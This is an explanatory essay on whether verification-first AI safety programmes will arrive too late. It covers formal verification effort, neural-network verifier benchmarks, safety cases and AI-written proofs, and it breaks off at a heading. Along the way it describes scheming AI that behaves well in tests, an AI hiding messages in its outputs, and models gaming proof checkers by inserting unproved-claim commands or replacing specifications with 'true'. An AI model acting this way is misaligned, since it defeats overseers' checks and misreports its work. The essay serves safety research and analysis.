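# The too-late objection to slow, verification-first AI safety programmes

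## What verification-first programmes promise and what the objection says

A verification-first research programme aims to establish, by mathematical proof or another argument that outsiders can check, that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. Companies and states, meanwhile, are building more capable AI as fast as they can because their rivals are doing the same. The too-late objection holds that these developers will have dangerous systems running before the researchers have their proofs. Someone who raises it can still accept that the mathematics would work, given time.

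Much of the debate concerns guaranteed safe AI, a family of research agendas with a common structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name, and its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Dalrymple also wrote the founding document of Safeguarded AI, the UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) programme that funds such work.

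### Testing a system and bounding its failures

AI developers mostly check a model by putting a large set of questions to it and counting the unsafe answers, or by asking skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can (red-teaming). They then fix the problems they found and release the model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) attributes the weakness of this approach to the limited range of the tests. A developer who finds no unsafe answers in a finite set of questions has learned rather little about the questions outside it. Users can also chain a model's outputs together in ways that no tester tried. When testing does reveal a fault, the developer can patch it but still doesn't know how many others remain.

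Dalrymple instead wants an upper bound on the chance of an unsafe outcome, stated before the system is in use. The bound would hold for every starting condition in a described family, even an infinite one. Tests can produce numbers too. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this inference assumes the roads stay as they were during the test, and human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. A proof also needs assumptions, but its advantage is that somebody has to write them down, so a regulator or a rival can challenge them.

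Formal verification, the established method for getting such proofs, means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a precisely stated property. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a program that comes with a proof that it will never run two motors at once in opposite directions. The proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs tried. The commenter also gives an example of something nobody knows how to prove, which is that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet. Proving this would require a description of the rest of the world as well as the program.

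### World model, safety specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI, the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, has three components. A world model is a formal description of how the AI's surroundings respond to what it does. A safety specification defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI's behaviour, or a single output, meets the specification according to the world model.

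An invented example shows how they fit together. ARIA's programme lists balancing electricity grids among its possible applications, though a real grid has far more parts than this one. A town gets its power from a gas plant, a wind farm and one line from the national grid, which can safely carry up to 100 megawatts. Every hour an AI proposes a setting for the gas plant, and the line has to supply whatever the gas plant and wind farm do not.

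The world model contains three entries for the coming hour. Demand exceeds 150 megawatts with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. The gas plant breaks down with a probability of at most 1 in 50,000. The wind farm produces between 10 and 40 megawatts, and the model assigns no probabilities within that range because the engineers do not trust any. The safety specification's only rule is that the chance of the line carrying more than 100 megawatts during the hour must be at most 1 in 10,000.

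The AI, looking for a cheap solution, proposes to run the gas plant at 35 megawatts. The verifier checks this against the worst wind the model allows. With demand at 150, the line would carry 150 − 35 − 10 = 105 megawatts, which is too much, so the proposal fails and the verifier returns this case as a counterexample. The AI tries again with 45 megawatts. The worst case is now 150 − 45 − 10 = 95, and the line can overload only if demand goes above 150 or the gas plant breaks down. The chance that at least one of these happens is no more than 1 in 100,000 plus 1 in 50,000, or 3 in 100,000. The rule allows 10 in 100,000, so the proposal passes, and the gatekeeper, the checking system between the AI and the grid, sends the setting to the gas plant. If no proposal had passed, a simpler backup controller would have taken over.

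On an ordinary day with 25 megawatts of wind, the setting that failed would have put only 90 megawatts on the line, even at peak demand. It could easily have passed a month of trials in ordinary weather.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give the scheme in symbols. The AI's policy, π, is the rule by which it picks actions from what it has observed. For each state of the world and each action, the world model, *m*, returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A simpler model would return only one distribution, but a set has room for entries like the wind. The specification, ψ, assigns every pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a permissible range. In the town, ψ is the probability of an overload and the permissible range runs from 0 to 1 in 10,000.

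Much of the scheme's appeal is that people can check a proof without looking inside the AI that produced it. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to do it. Omohundro, replying to Dickson, describes an arrangement in which an untrusted AI delivers a design along with a proof, and a trusted system checks the proof with little effort before anyone uses the design. Ammann's 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* keeps this division of labour, although she has since turned the ARIA programme more towards tools for verifying software and infrastructure.

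The word "guarantee" covers several grades of assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10, and count only the top three levels as strong. At level 8, the verifier searches the system's possible states and can measure, after a finite run, how much it has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires that a human can read and check the proof. World models have a similar scale, with black-box simulators near the bottom and models that human experts have fully audited well above them. A programme that accepts a lower grade might finish years earlier.

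### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds relative to the model. If the wind drops to nothing, which the model ruled out, the town's line may have to carry 105 megawatts even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares incoming data with the model and switches to the backup controller when the two diverge. They also show how allowing for error in the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the specification holds in the real world over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99.8 per cent for a day but only about 42 per cent for a year. This is one reason advocates talk of guarantees that cover short periods and that operators then renew.

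In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann answers the complaint that no model matches the world by arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact, so long as it is vague rather than false. If the engineers had let wind power range from 0 to 40 megawatts, the guarantee would have covered the calm hour, but the gas plant would have had to run at 50 megawatts when 45 would usually do. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this scheme moves the problem without solving it, because somebody must still show that the model is close enough to reality. The specification is also limited, since the town's rule covers only one line and would allow a setting that protected the line but ruined the gas plant.

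Ammann describes the approach as a way to contain an advanced AI while still getting useful work out of it, not as a way to shape what it wants. An AI with harmful goals could go on proposing settings for years, and each one that met the rule would pass. It might even hide a message in its choice among acceptable settings. To prevent that, Ammann would also require a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one, so that the AI could only give the answer or withhold it. She expects the approach to suit grids, supply chains and other domains that scientists understand well. She does not think it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it formally.

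### The objection as an inequality

A verified method comes too late if

**M + L > T + D**

M is the date when the method becomes usable. L is the adoption lag, the time from M until the developers of dangerous systems use the method. T is the date when dangerous capability, a level of AI ability at which failure or misuse could cause catastrophe, would arrive without a pause. A pause is any deliberate stop or slowdown in training or deploying more capable AI, and D is how long it delays that arrival. As an illustration, a method that becomes usable in 2038 and takes three years to spread is in place in 2041. If dangerous capability would have arrived in 2032 and a pause delays it by two years, to 2034, the method is seven years late.

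Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about the inequality, because they put the threshold for T in different places. Ammann aims at a band of capability that begins above systems that could greatly help a malicious person do large-scale harm and ends below systems that could discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. Dickson counts AI-written misinformation and a higher risk of biological weapons among the serious threats, and expects them very soon if they are not here already. A method could be in time for Ammann's threshold and far too late for Dickson's. M is equally ambiguous, since "usable" might refer to a verified kill switch or to the control of a national economy. If the method can never work, M is infinite and the inequality holds trivially. Much of what critics write about world models is an argument for a very large M.

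The usual replies each address a different part of the inequality. One is that AI will speed up verification, which makes M earlier. The same progress probably makes T earlier too, so the reply succeeds only if M moves further than T. Another reply splits M into several dates. Dalrymple and colleagues say that machines nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places, may be feasible even if the most ambitious plans are not. Advocates of Scientist AI, LawZero's proposed system that would make honest predictions and have no goals of its own, can similarly argue for early use.

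Those who think racing developers can be slowed are trying to raise D. A pause by one company raises D only to the extent that its rivals also hold back or are well behind. Dalrymple suggests that D may depend on M. In his 2024 plan, the leading players would agree to keep powerful AI inside verified systems only if they believed the wait would be short (under 15 years) and would bring benefits along the way.

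Regulation could change both L and D. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making artificial general intelligence (AGI) illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Such a law would reduce L, because developers would have to adopt the method to sell anything. If governments could enforce it everywhere, it would also extend D for as long as the proofs took.

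The claim that late methods can still be adopted is about what counts as "late" and does not challenge any of the four terms. On this view, T + D is the start of a dangerous period that could last for years, during which a new method might still prevent the worst outcomes. If so, the right-hand side of the inequality should be the last date at which adopting the method would still help.

### Worthless, or merely second best

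People draw two conclusions from the inequality. The strong one is that verification-first programmes are worthless. This follows only if the inequality holds for every useful part of the work as well as for the finished system, and if a method that arrives late does no good at all. Dickson comes nearest to this conclusion. He ends his essay by telling researchers to look "elsewhere, beyond formal verification" for solutions to the gravest threats, but he still expects formal verification to make driverless cars safer and to be worth having in the software of power plants and water treatment works.

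The weak conclusion is that the money and the people would do more good elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds holds something like it, though his reasons have more to do with how hard the problem is than with dates. He likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but he would rather see researchers work on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. The weak conclusion is much harder to refute than the strong one. If engineers put a provably secure login system into service next year, the strong conclusion would be false, but the weak one could still be true, since the same engineers might have prevented more harm by doing something else. To defend the weak conclusion properly, though, a critic has to name the alternative and estimate what it would achieve, neither of which can be derived from the inequality.

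Ammann argues that guaranteed safe AI is worth serious investment given what anyone can know beforehand, though she does not predict that it will succeed. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise ask for a portfolio that is useful at any time, with low-effort tests for systems that arrive soon and stronger guarantees being developed for later ones. Hatfield-Dodds also wants a portfolio, but disagrees with them about how large a share formal verification should get.

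## The case that verified methods will come too late

### Two programs that people have proved correct

Critics who place M far in the future can start with ordinary software. Researchers have been trying to prove operating systems correct since the 1970s. The best-known successes in software verification, the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, date from the 2000s, and both teams recorded how much effort the work took.

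A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It keeps the other programs apart, so a mistake in it can undo every other protection on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of code it covers.

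The main theorem states that the C program can do nothing that a shorter, more abstract specification does not allow. It follows that the kernel never crashes and always returns from a call, provided the compiler, the hardware and the unverified code work properly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the kernel's binary code behaves as the C program does, so nobody has to trust the compiler any more. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what.

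Designing and writing seL4 took a little over two person-years, and proving it correct took about 20 more. Nine of those 20 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and the team guessed that a second kernel of the same kind would need only six person-years of proof. At that rate, one person could verify about 1,250 lines of code a year. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, so verifying it would take about 24,000 person-years. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because it assumes that effort grows in proportion to length. The seL4 proof depends on more than 150 statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. Most of them depend on one another, and a new feature has to preserve them all.

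Changes take a lot of work for the same reason. When the team added a faster way for programs to answer each other's requests, they changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort. Leading AI developers release new models every few months. If each model's proof took a year to repair, the company would have replaced the model before the proof was ready.

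The CompCert compiler required less work. A compiler translates a program from the language people write into processor instructions, and CompCert's proof shows that the translated program behaves as the original prescribes. The first published version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. About three-quarters of those lines were the correctness proof. That version covered a large part of C and produced code for one family of processors. CompCert now handles almost all of C, as standardised in 2011, on four families, so a proof can evidently grow with its program if the program grows slowly enough.

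Both teams could also say what correct behaviour was, an advantage that someone verifying an advanced AI would lack. The CompCert team had to settle some points that the C standard leaves open, but nobody disputes that a compiled program should do what its source code says. There is no comparable statement of what it means for a general-purpose AI to behave safely.

### How large a network the tools can handle

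Methods for verifying ordinary code do not carry over directly to neural networks, because a network's behaviour comes from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than from instructions written line by line. A separate group of researchers builds tools to prove properties of networks. Since 2020 they have held a yearly competition in which each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

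The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, designed in 2014. The tools had to show that changing certain pixels by a limited amount could not change the label. Some of the 18 problems let only one pixel vary and others let all of them, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18. But this benchmark was made for the 2022 competition. It was still in use when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported on the previous round, and nothing larger has replaced it since.

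OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their flagship models, but some of their competitors do. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

Size is only part of the trouble, as a selection of the 2026 results shows:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
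| Residual networks (small images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Power-grid predictors | up to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers (small images) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The transformers matter most here because chatbots are transformers too. The benchmark's proposers knew that the tools would struggle, so they made the networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers each. These networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The tools had to check only whether changing each pixel's value by up to 1/255 could alter the label. The winner still failed on 77 of the 200 problems within the limit of 100 seconds each, though the proposers had already removed the cases that a simpler method could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the proposers warn that this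 set is poor at exposing false proofs, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

The sentence classifiers are less like a chatbot than they appear. One of them must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model, which nobody verifies, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools check only the tiny network that classifies those lists. Even for that network, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false, meaning that for each of these the tools found an input the network got wrong.

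The objection depends on how fast verification work grows with network size, which is unclear. One researcher trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 properties per network. Widening one network raised the share of unfinished problems from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent, but widening another, which had to withstand larger changes to the image, made no difference. Nobody can confidently extrapolate from results like these to a network with a trillion parameters.

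The verdicts are also weaker than a proof in the seL4 sense. The tools contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers in the main track that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. For now, anyone who relies on a verdict is mostly trusting the tool. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

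### Checking the output instead

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can accept nearly all of this, because their verifier checks proposals, not the network that makes them. A proposal of 45 megawatts for the town's gas plant would get the same check whether it came from an engineer or an AI with a trillion parameters.

CompCert already contains a small version of this arrangement. Proving that a clever optimisation always works can be very hard, so CompCert's developers let unproved code do the optimising in some stages of the translation. A separate checker then compares the result with the original and rejects the result if it cannot establish that the two behave alike. The developers had to prove only the checker correct, which saved a good deal of work because the checker is smaller and simpler than the code it checks.

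The competition figures are therefore strong evidence against plans to prove a frontier model safe by analysing its parameters, but much weaker evidence against the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. They still matter to that proposal because an AI's output can itself be a neural network, such as a controller that sets the gas plant every few seconds. The gatekeeper would then have to verify that network, though it would be a small one. The power-grid benchmark is similar. Its networks predict how to run a grid, and the properties to be verified limit how far the predictions can break constraints such as the capacity of a line. α,β-CROWN settled all but one of those problems.

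The remaining difficulty is the one Hatfield-Dodds pointed to. CompCert's checker compares two programs that each have a formal description, whereas a gatekeeper compares a proposal with a description of part of the world, which somebody has to write and defend. If only outputs are checked, M no longer depends on the size of the network, but it still includes the time needed for the modelling, and the competition provides no evidence about how long that will take.

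### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reaches a pessimistic conclusion that does not rely on the limits of theorem provers. In January 2025 he estimated that companies would have less than a 20 per cent chance of making high-assurance safety cases if, within four years, they built and used an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work that can be done remotely. A high-assurance safety case is a structured, auditable argument that the risk from a system is very low. It can include mathematical proof, but it can also draw on experiments, monitoring and expert judgement. So if Greenblatt is right, companies on that timeline will probably fail to meet even a standard looser than proof.

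His threshold for "very low" is a total existential risk of 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He chose the number by asking what level of risk would make it roughly acceptable to go ahead instead of waiting for better safeguards, if nobody else were racing. About 0.7 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and waiting could mean losing some people whose deaths advanced AI might have prevented. He has some sympathy for a threshold of 1 per cent.

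The first obstacle is security. Even every precaution a company takes with its own copy of a model will do little good if a foreign intelligence service steals the parameters and runs the model without those precautions. Greenblatt thinks a convincing case would very likely need the highest of the five security levels for AI developers defined by RAND, a research institute. A company at that level could withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. He does not expect any company to reach it within four years, especially not without crippling its productivity.

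Scheming is the other main obstacle. An AI schemes if it hides goals its developers did not intend, behaving well in tests so that it can pursue those goals later. Good behaviour in tests is therefore only weak evidence that an AI is honest, because a schemer would pass too. Greenblatt considers a lucky case, which he thinks is perhaps 15 per cent likely, where everything researchers can observe points away from scheming. He imagines that his estimate of the probability of scheming might then fall to around 3 per cent, which is still twelve times his bar. The company would have to reduce the risk further by other means, such as control, meaning safeguards that prevent a catastrophe even if the AI is scheming. He sees a 40 per cent chance that control could not feasibly reduce the risk tenfold without making the company uncompetitive, and a 25 per cent chance that the same is true of a fourfold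 reduction.

Part of his argument is that a company may be unable to make a safety case even if scheming never becomes a problem. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it never does. A company in a future without the problem sees much the same evidence as a company in a future with it, so both have to report a risk of 20 per cent. The case must also persuade an outside auditor, which is harder than collecting enough evidence to convince one expert who has months to study it.

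Greenblatt's estimate also allows for help from earlier AI systems and is still below 20 per cent. He thinks a safety case for a looser standard, 5 per cent risk, is more feasible but would probably need the same level of security.

Of these reasons, security applies fully to verification-first programmes, since a thief who runs a stolen model will not install the gatekeeper. Scheming matters less, since a developer who used the AI only through a gatekeeper might not need to rule it out. But Greenblatt has in mind an AI that does nearly everything a remote worker can do, including the company's own research, and Ammann herself thinks the approach is unpromising where natural language is involved. A proof that the AI runs a power grid safely would cover very little of what such a company wants from it.

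Greenblatt's estimate, now a year and three-quarters old, applies only if an AI of this kind arrives within four years, by January 2029, and he did not claim that it would. When he wrote, no leading company had clearly committed itself to high-assurance safety cases, and the clearest development since then has gone the way he expected. Anthropic was reputed to be the company most likely to stop if it could not show that its systems were safe. Greenblatt doubted that it would, and noted that its policy already let it relax its safeguards if others pressed ahead without them. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. The new policy, set out in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, April 2026), relies on published roadmaps and risk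 reports. Greenblatt had argued that where development will go ahead anyway, analysing the risk is often more useful than trying to make a safety case.

### Why a rival need not wait

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the competitive part of the objection in general terms before today's chatbots existed. He imagines two projects with the same ideas about how to build advanced AI and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to have a better than one-in-four chance of producing an aligned system, meaning one that pursues what its makers intended. He argues that the careful project will normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

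On this estimate, a careful project needs at least four and a half years if the careless one needs three, and at least twelve if the careless one needs ten. These figures are calendar time for work whose steps have to follow one another, so the careful project can't make up the difference just by hiring more people. It has to start with a large enough lead or persuade the other project to slow down. For example, a developer that is a year ahead but needs 18 extra months for safety finishes six months behind.

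The history of the seL4 kernel makes the thesis plausible for verification in particular. Proving the kernel correct took about nine times as much labour as designing and writing it. The team expected a second kernel to take eight person-years in all, twice what a standard estimation model predicts for an ordinary kernel with no proof. These figures measure labour, not calendar time, so they do not confirm Yudkowsky's figure of 50 per cent, but they do suggest that it is low for a project that requires proofs.

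Lateness matters more for AI than for compilers, because a proof about one company's AI system doesn't protect people from another company's. A carmaker that compiles its braking software with CompCert avoids the compiler bugs that CompCert excludes, whatever compiler its competitors use. Dangerous AI can harm people who never chose to use it. In the inequality, the fastest developer therefore sets T, while the careful developer's extra time counts towards M. The careful developer may also run out of money while it waits, since customers will buy the system that is already on sale.

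The thesis has held up only in part, because some alignment work has made products better and developers adopted it without any pressure. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The training made the model follow instructions, which safety researchers wanted and customers would pay for. Yudkowsky would say that this kind of training does not produce the alignment he has in mind, but the example shows that a safety method need not put its user at a competitive disadvantage. Proofs could have the same commercial appeal for power station operators, who already worry about failure, though someone who wants help with an email is unlikely to wait 18 months for a proof.

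### What the objectors would fund instead

If the objection is right, funders need to decide what else to support. Greenblatt advises people who expect short timelines to plan for developers in a hurry. Some will take the danger seriously but feel unable to delay for long. Others will care much less and leave the problem to a handful of worried employees. Neither sort will wait for a complete safety case, so Greenblatt looks for work that helps even when the company goes ahead. He favours tests that show which safeguards work best, and tests that could produce evidence of danger clear enough to convince outsiders. He is less keen on tests whose only use is to fill a gap in a safety case, because he thinks the company will carry on even if the results are bad.

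Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a more detailed plan in January 2025. He assumed that an AI able to replace a top researcher at an AI company might arrive in 2027, and asked what would have to be in place by then if nobody made a major breakthrough. At a minimum, he wrote, the company must protect its model's parameters to at least RAND's fourth security level, one below the level Greenblatt requires. The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must also either not be scheming or be caught in time.

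Most of his first priorities follow from these conditions. Developers should keep building models that reason in words people can read, and should monitor both the reasoning and the models' actions. They also need control measures that would still work if the written reasoning became unreliable, and a much better understanding of how scheming arises. None of his first priorities depends on a formal model of the world. He puts interpretability, which means working out what a network is computing from its internal activity, in a second group to pursue if there is capacity.

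Hobbhahn's measures supply the named alternative that the weak conclusion, that the money would do more good elsewhere, needed. They can start on the models that companies already have, and a partial success is still useful. Reading an AI's reasoning, for example, is worthwhile even without a finished model of the electricity grid. Someone who thinks that 2027 or 2028 is the likely date therefore has a strong reason to prefer his list. But neither he nor Greenblatt estimates what another million pounds would achieve in control research compared with formal verification, and not all specialists in proof would make good red-teamers. The alternatives may also fail. On Greenblatt's own figures, there is a sizeable chance that control cannot deliver even a fourfold reduction in risk at a price companies would pay.

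None of this shows that verification-first programmes are worthless. seL4 and CompCert show that large proofs are slow to produce, but also that two useful ones have existed for well over a decade. The network competition has little bearing on methods that check outputs. Greenblatt's threshold is a poor measure of whether a method is worth having. In his own lucky case, a verified safeguard that cut the risk from 3 per cent to 0.75 per cent would remove three-quarters of the danger, yet the company would still be at three times his limit and would have no high-assurance safety case.

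The choice between the two lists is not clear-cut, because they partly overlap. Greenblatt and Hobbhahn both treat protecting model parameters as a high priority, and the servers that hold those parameters run on operating systems. A verified kernel blocks some of the ways an attacker could take over such a server, though it does not protect against a bribed employee.

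## The reply that AI will speed up verification

### Dickson's dilemma

Proving the seL4 kernel correct took about 20 person-years because people wrote the proof by hand. If AI could write such proofs, M, the date when verified methods become usable, might come much sooner. Dickson accepts part of this reply in his essay, since he expects AI to become better at finding proofs. But he thinks most of the difficulty is in building the world model and writing the safety specification, which has to be done before there is anything to prove. He sees no sign that AI will soon do this for the threats that worry him most.

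This leaves advocates with a dilemma. An AI weak enough to be safe will help only with the proofs, while one strong enough to produce the models would already be dangerous, so its help would come "too late". Dickson doubts that even artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI about as good as a human expert at any task, would be enough. Human experts have already put millions of hours into physics, biological modelling and brain scanning, he argues, and they are still far from the models that verification would need. He doesn't see why many more experts of the same quality should change that. On his argument, major help will come only from superintelligent AI, if at all.

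Dickson's argument from hours is weaker than it looks. A million hours is about 500 working years, and he imagines AI adding several orders of magnitude more expert labour. A thousandfold increase would turn those 500 years into half a million, which should matter a good deal for any problem that people solve mainly by thinking. His argument from computation and measurement is stronger. In 2022 researchers simulated only 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. That work took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data that people still had to correct, and an AI that thinks faster than they do would still have to wait for the scanning.

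### Assistants whose work people can read

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach can be ready in time only if people become much faster at producing formal models and specifications than they have ever been. She argues that AI can speed up this work without taking it over. She has in mind an assistant like the tools that already complete and correct programmers' code. It would draft parts of a model when an expert asks, suggest edits to existing parts, and look for cases that the model allows but the expert would find surprising. With the town's power grid, for example, it might ask the engineers whether they really meant that the wind farm could never produce less than 10 megawatts.

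The assistant would be a narrow system, trained to be very good at one modelling language, and experts could read and check everything in the finished model. Ammann rejects full automation because a mistaken or scheming AI could introduce an error into the model on which every later guarantee depends. As evidence that such assistants are close, she cites coding tools, progress on mathematics tests, and WorldCoder, an AI agent that writes its model of its surroundings as a program.

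Ammann also thinks Dickson exaggerates how much needs modelling. He claims that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body over several years. She replies that only a precise prediction would require this. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution. Biologists would still have to show that the model misses no route into a cell, but this is a much smaller task than simulating a body.

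Omohundro's reply relies more on automation. He says that if AI advances as fast as people with short timelines predict, AI systems will do most of the work of building safe infrastructure. People have to decide what they want those systems to accomplish, and they can start before the systems become dangerous. A commenter accepted the point about automation but doubted that it addressed the main bottleneck. The commenter was worried about the adoption lag, L in the inequality, because programmers would have to change how they work and owners would have to replace a lot of existing equipment. Omohundro answered that programmers need not learn formal verification, since they can tell an AI to do it, but he suspected that most won't bother until AI has caused some disasters.

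In both replies, people still have to do work that limits the speed of the whole process. Ammann's experts must read the models, and Omohundro's must know what to ask for.

### Why nobody has to trust the author of a proof

In a language such as Lean, a small trusted checker accepts a proof step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A confused or malicious AI could therefore get a false theorem accepted only if the checker had a fault.

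The protection covers only the step from the axioms to the theorem. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts lists and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. An AI could prove that in a line or two, and the checker would rightly accept the proof. The specification does not require the output to contain the same items as the input, and a proof checker cannot detect that this requirement is missing.

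Anyone who relies on a proof must therefore read the theorem and the definitions behind it, and check that the AI has not tampered with either. Such tampering happens in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had to screen for it when they tested language models on verified programming in *A benchmark for vericoding*. One trick was to insert a command that makes the checker accept a claim without proof. Another was to replace the property the model had to prove with "true". Simple rules block both tricks, as long as people settle the specification beforehand and don't let the AI edit it.

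### How well AI now writes verified programs

Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, use "vericoding" to mean having an AI write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. They assembled 12,504 specifications in three languages and gave nine models up to five attempts at most tasks, showing them the checker's error messages after each failure. In Dafny, 82 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for much of the proof, while a Lean user has to supply more of the steps.

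These figures pool the successes of all nine models. The best single model managed about 68 per cent in Dafny, 31 per cent in Verus and 18 per cent in Lean. The paper's best-known claim, that success at verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year, compares one model with several combined. The best single model in 2025 reached 89 per cent, which is still rapid progress. But most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and success fell as programs got longer.

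A year later, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using parts of 43 real software projects translated into Lean and 2,705 specifications that people had reviewed. An AI agent, meaning a model that can edit files and run the checker by itself, had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove every specification. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, partly because it was still writing proofs when time ran out.

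GPT-5.5 proved 87 per cent of the specifications but completed only 63 per cent of the projects, because a few hard proofs could prevent a project from being completed. For many of these proofs, the agent had to invent an invariant (a statement that must always stay true, like those used in the seL4 proof) and then use it in several places. Every agent failed to complete the same ten projects, whether or not it was given working code to start from.

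The largest demonstration so far is a proof of an entire operating system kernel, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich, computer scientists at MIT, had reported by autumn 2026 in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). The kernel is xv6, a small Unix-like system that students use. It has 6,657 lines of code, somewhat fewer than seL4. As recently as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used a theorem from seL4 to illustrate what language models get wrong. Two reasoning models identified the project the theorem came from but could not use its standard proof command correctly.

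Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the kernel. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not report their hours, but if both had worked on nothing else for all 102 days, the total would be a little under one person-year, compared with about 20 for the seL4 proof. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 during the work.

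The two projects proved different things. The xv6 theorem covers several processors running at once, sudden power failures and the exact bytes the processors execute. It guarantees, for instance, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system prints nothing else apart from a listed error. But it does not guarantee that the system will ever print anything, or that one program cannot leak data to another. The seL4 team has since proved limits on how information can flow. Even allowing generously for these differences, agents have cut the human labour of verifying a small kernel by a large factor.

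AI agents have also made proofs easier to maintain. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the xv6 source code and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, whereas updating the proofs for one new feature took the seL4 team a person-year. Most of the xv6 changes were probably smaller than that feature, but repairs this quick could keep up with an AI company's releases.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now do better than more specialised proof systems. This is convenient for verification-first programmes, since AI companies pay to improve these agents. But the same models also bring T, the arrival of dangerous capability, closer.

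### Hundreds of theorems from one model

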